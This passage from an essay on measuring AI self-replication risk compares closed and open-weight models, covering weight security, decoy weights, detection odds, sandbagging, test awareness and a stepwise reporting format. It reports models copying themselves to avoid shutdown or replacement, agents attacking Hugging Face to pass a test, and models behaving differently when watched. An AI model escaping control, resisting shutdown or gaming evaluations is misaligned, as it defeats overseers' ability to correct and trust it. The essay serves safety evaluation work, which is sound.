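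A more relevant reason appears in Anthropic's explanation of an earlier change, made in May 2025, which narrowed the range of insiders that ASL-3 security had to stop. Anthropic said the threats it associated with automated AI research generally didn't depend on weight theft, but involved AI systems "engaging in autonomous internal sabotage". It would learn little about sabotage inside the company by testing whether a model can set up an outside server.

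OpenAI made a similar change in 2025. According to Air and colleagues, the second version of its Preparedness Framework moved replication from a "tracked" category to a "research" category, so the results of replication tests no longer determine whether OpenAI can release a model.

These changes came while models were rapidly improving at the UK institute's replication tasks. A cynical explanation is that the companies removed a limit shortly before they would have reached it. Anthropic's explanation is that internal sabotage matters more. That is reasonable for a company that keeps its weights on guarded servers, and it fits the July incident at OpenAI, where agents did serious damage without moving any model. But it doesn't justify dropping replication tests for open-weight models, which nobody needs to steal and whose developers don't control most of the copies.

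### Do the tests matter if the weights are out of reach?

Some people argue that replication tests hardly matter for a closed model, because the AI can't replicate outside the company without its weights, which it can't get. In the earlier invented example, Alder has a 0.01 chance of obtaining its weights and a 0.24 chance of then running a copy for a year. Even if a test showed its operating skill was perfect, its chance of doing both would rise only from 0.0024 to 0.01, about fourfold.

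Alder's developer may be much less certain about the 0.01. Suppose the true chance could be anywhere from 0.0001 to 0.1. The overall risk then varies by a factor of a thousand. If the developer can investigate only one of the two, it should investigate its security.

However, how much that security lowers the risk depends on Alder's ability to run a copy. Halving Alder's chance of getting the weights, from 0.01 to 0.005, lowers the overall risk by 0.0012. If Alder's chance of running a copy were 0.01 instead of 0.24, the same improvement would lower the risk by only 0.00005. A replication test can therefore help a company decide how much to spend on protecting its weights and predict what might happen if they leak anyway.

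Hacking tests and security audits are better evidence about access to the weights, but both are incomplete. A hacking test measures the model's skill on a network other than the company's own. In the December test, for example, two OpenAI models broke into every simulated network they finished attacking. An audit examines the company's real network, but usually with human attackers, who may be worse than the model at finding software flaws and better at persuading a receptionist to let them in.

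A company could combine them by letting the model attack the company's own network from an ordinary coding agent's sandbox. The target could be decoy weights, so success wouldn't put the real ones at risk. Anthropic's 2024 security plans included fake model weights among the traps for intruders.

Suppose Alder makes 300 attempts and fails every time. This would cost about $50,000 at $168 per attempt, the median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs in December. If Alder's true success rate were 1%, it would fail 300 times in a row only about 5% of the time, so the rate is probably lower. But even a 1% chance per attempt isn't reassuring if Alder can keep trying.

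The company should therefore also record how often its security team notices a failed attempt. If the company stops Alder after the first failure it notices, Alder's chance of succeeding before then is

s ÷ (s + (1 − s) × d)

where *s* is the chance that an attempt succeeds and *d* is the chance that the team notices a failure. With *s* at 1%, Alder's chance is about 2% if the team notices half of the failures, but about 17% if it notices only one in twenty. A replication test that starts with the weights already on the agent's machine can't measure either number.

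Anthropic now relies on several kinds of evidence together. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues separately for a series of claims, such as that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities. It also lists weight security, sandboxing and code review among the measures that can block harm. Combining evidence suits a closed model better than a single replication score would, because weak operating skill, strong security and good monitoring can each prevent a copy outside the company from lasting.

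### Testing a model before publishing its weights

Once Birch's weights are public, the main remaining obstacle is the skill to operate them, which includes finding hardware. Replication tests are therefore much more relevant to Birch than to Alder.

The timing of the test also matters more, because Birch's developer can't withdraw copies that other people have downloaded. It has to test before publication, while the result can still change the decision.

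A common reply is that a model's failure on a test before publication is weak evidence of what it will do later. Other people will train the published model further and build better harnesses for it, and the developer can't know in advance how much this will improve it. Kinniment and colleagues likewise say that their own results "do not upper-bound the risk from a particular model".

Harnesses have made a big difference to agents' test results in the past. The AI Security Institute compared agents on SWE-bench, a set of software tasks. In late 2024, the average success rate with the best outside harness was almost 40% higher than that of the best model with a basic harness. Newer models with a basic harness still did worse than the previous generation's best agent. A test with a basic harness could therefore underestimate a published model by about a generation of progress. The gap had narrowed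 by the institute's latest tests in 2025, but the institute couldn't tell whether it would stay narrow.

Replication research gives some support to this reply too. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reported that their models failed most replication tasks. Pan and colleagues then got models that generally scored lower on public leaderboards to make complete copies of themselves, and they say the earlier tests didn't bring out the models' full abilities. That probably explains part of the difference, but their own agents also had some help, such as a ready-made launch script.

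Developers can allow for future improvements by leaving a margin, but they don't know how large it should be. Anthropic's original policy called for a margin that would cover a sixfold scale-up of a model. In 2024 Anthropic dropped the fixed number because the science wasn't good enough to predict the right one. It also admitted that some of its past tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. The margin for a closed model only has to last until the next round of tests, while the margin for a published model has to cover every improvement that anyone will make while people still use the weights.

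A failed replication test gives only limited reassurance about an open-weight model, and less as time passes. A success is much more informative, because if Birch can already replicate with an ordinary harness under realistic conditions, later improvements can only make it better. Its developer then has a strong reason not to publish the weights. A developer can make failure more informative by giving a skilled team several weeks to train the model for replication and improve its harness. If Birch still can't get a copy running after that, an ordinary user probably won't succeed next month, though a well-funded group might next year.

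The developer should run the same tests on the best model that is already public. Suppose Birch completes the whole sequence in 30% of runs. If the best existing open-weight model manages 28%, publishing Birch adds little to the risk, but if that model manages only 3%, publishing Birch adds a lot. Developers can misuse this comparison. If five developers in a row each publish a model that scores five points higher than the last, each can call its own contribution small, but together they have raised the success rate by 25 points. To address this, Anthropic promises in its policy to acknowledge when a model's risk is high in absolute terms, even if competitors' models are just as risky.

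### A model that can replicate may not try

Most replication tests measure ability. Kinniment and colleagues wanted to know what the agents could do, so when a model wrote that it couldn't complete a task, a researcher replaced the refusal with a sentence saying the model would make a plan. This usually stopped further refusals. In the fake-email test, about 6% of the agent's actions were refusals that researchers overrode.

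Evidence about propensity, meaning how likely a model is to try to replicate, has to come from runs where nobody tells it to. The AI Security Institute reported no spontaneous attempts in its tests, which covered models released up to October 2025. In other experiments, models did try to copy themselves, but researchers had given them strong reasons to do so.

Pan and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-72B to analyse a file about a system update, which said that the current system would be permanently shut down because of its self-replication risk. The model then copied itself to another machine. The researchers describe this as happening without explicit instructions. Nobody had told the model to replicate, but its instructions did tell it to "maintain the system's persistent operation and preserve ongoing processes", and copying itself was one way to do that. The researchers report a successful run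 but don't give a rate.

Air and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which leading models sometimes tried to copy their weights to outside servers after learning that a new model would replace them. Claude 3 Opus often copied out its weights in an experiment where researchers had first trained it on documents about a threat to its values. These results show that a model may try to copy itself when doing so serves a goal it already has, but not how often such situations arise in ordinary use.

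Most of the models in Zhang and colleagues' cluster experiment added copies of themselves to handle heavy traffic. They had permission, so this wasn't rogue behaviour, but it suggests that an AI might make its first unauthorised copy while trying to get its work done.

The July incident at OpenAI fits this explanation, because the agents attacked Hugging Face to pass a test and, as far as investigators could tell, weren't trying to escape. By 2026, models had shown they would break into other people's systems on their own initiative, but this is different from wanting to keep a copy of themselves running.

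A lack of attempts in tests is weak evidence about rare behaviour. In a related search, the AI Security Institute looked through more than 2,700 test transcripts for signs that models were deliberately underperforming, which researchers call sandbagging, and found none. Even if a model does something in one of every 10,000 runs, a search of that size will miss it about three times out of four:

(1 − 1/10,000)²⁷⁰⁰ ≈ 0.76

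A popular model may run millions of times a day, and at that rate it would do the same thing at least a hundred times daily.

Evaluations are also less reliable when models recognise them. The institute found a few cases in which models noticed they were being evaluated and acted differently. Anthropic warns in its current policy that models may become better at detecting and manipulating tests, and in its August risk report it lists the possibility that models recognise tests more often than it believes.

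A model that wants to seem harmless can fail a replication task on purpose (sandbagging) or behave well in a propensity test because it knows somebody is watching. In both cases the measured risk is too low. The AI Security Institute tried to detect sandbagging by reading models' internal activity. This worked well on small models but less well on a larger model that had to use tools, and replication requires a lot of tool use.

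Researchers can reduce the problem in ability tests by training the model to do the task as well as it can. That doesn't work for propensity tests, because the training would change the behaviour the tests are meant to measure. Studying what agents do in ordinary work helps more with propensity. METR did some of this for its *Frontier Risk Report*, when it examined how companies used and monitored agents internally.

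The developer of a closed model can monitor most of its use this way, but the publisher of an open-weight model can't. Propensity results are also less informative for open-weight models, because anyone can retrain such a model or give it a goal in the prompt.

We need both measurements to estimate how many rogue copies to expect. Suppose people start ten million runs of each model a year, and the model tries to set up an outside copy in one of every million runs, so each model makes ten attempts a year. Using the earlier invented numbers, Alder's attempts would lead to an average of 0.024 copies that last a year, and Birch's would lead to 2.4. If better training cut the rate of attempts by 90%, both numbers would fall by 90%. But Birch's figure still wouldn't include copies that people start deliberately.

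### What a useful report would contain

Most published results combine several steps into one score or test each skill separately. Neither approach shows how likely a model is to complete the whole sequence, or how publishing its weights would change that likelihood. The results would be more useful if evaluators reported each step separately, counting only runs that had passed the earlier steps, and described what access the agent had.

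Air and colleagues already do part of this by reporting, for each model, what share of the runs that reached one milestone also reached the next. Multiplying these shares gives the overall success rate, which is 81% for Claude Opus 4.6.

The disadvantage is that few runs reach the later steps. In the runs against the first target, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B transferred its weights only nine times. It got a working copy each time, but with so few attempts, the true success rate could be as low as about 70%. To get more data, researchers can prepare the result of an earlier step themselves and start new runs from there. They should report doing this, because a machine they set up is probably tidier than one an agent has just broken into.

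Suppose Alder's developer is considering publishing its weights. The developer could test both the current closed version and the version that outsiders would have. For the published version, a team gets six weeks to train the model for replication, improve the harness and compress the weights. The numbers in the table are invented.

| Step, given the earlier ones | What the agent starts with | Closed version | Published version |
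|---|---|---|---|
| Obtain the weights | A normal coding sandbox at the company | 0 of 300 | Download |
| Obtain hardware | The weights, but no money or accounts | 12 of 40 | 16 of 40 |
| Start the model | Suitable chips, and only public inference software | 20 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
| Pay for 30 days | A working copy | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Avoid shutdown for those 30 days | The same copy, with a team searching for it | 4 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
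| Make another copy | The machine as the agent left it | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

The published version is easier to start because the team has adapted it to public software. It is also easier to hide, because searchers have to distinguish the rogue copy from legitimate ones, whereas they can treat any outside copy of the closed version as stolen. The test conditions should reflect both differences.

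Multiplying the results from obtaining hardware to avoiding shutdown gives the chance of running for 30 days once the weights are available:

- Closed version: 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 1.5%
- Published version: 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 9%

The closed version also has to get its weights, and the 300 failures suggest that each attempt has a less than 1% chance of succeeding. Its overall chance of success is therefore probably below 0.015%, compared with 9% after publication. Access to the weights accounts for a factor of 100 in this roughly 600-fold difference, and easier operation accounts for a factor of six. A single replication score would not show either factor.

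The report should also include some complete runs that start with only the weights. If much more than 9% of these succeed, some hidden factor is probably helping the agent with several steps at once, and multiplying the results for each step underestimates the risk. Refusals need a separate column so that readers can distinguish them from inability. The report should also list unprompted attempts separately, along with the number of ordinary runs the developer searched to find them.

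Thorough testing would take time, and Anthropic's experience in biology shows that slow studies can be out of date before they finish. But prepared starting points let researchers test all the steps at once, so the whole report might take about three months: six weeks to improve the model, a month to see which copies survive, and some time to check the results. A developer that would lose its lead by waiting could release Alder as a closed model in the meantime and publish the weights later if the results were good enough.
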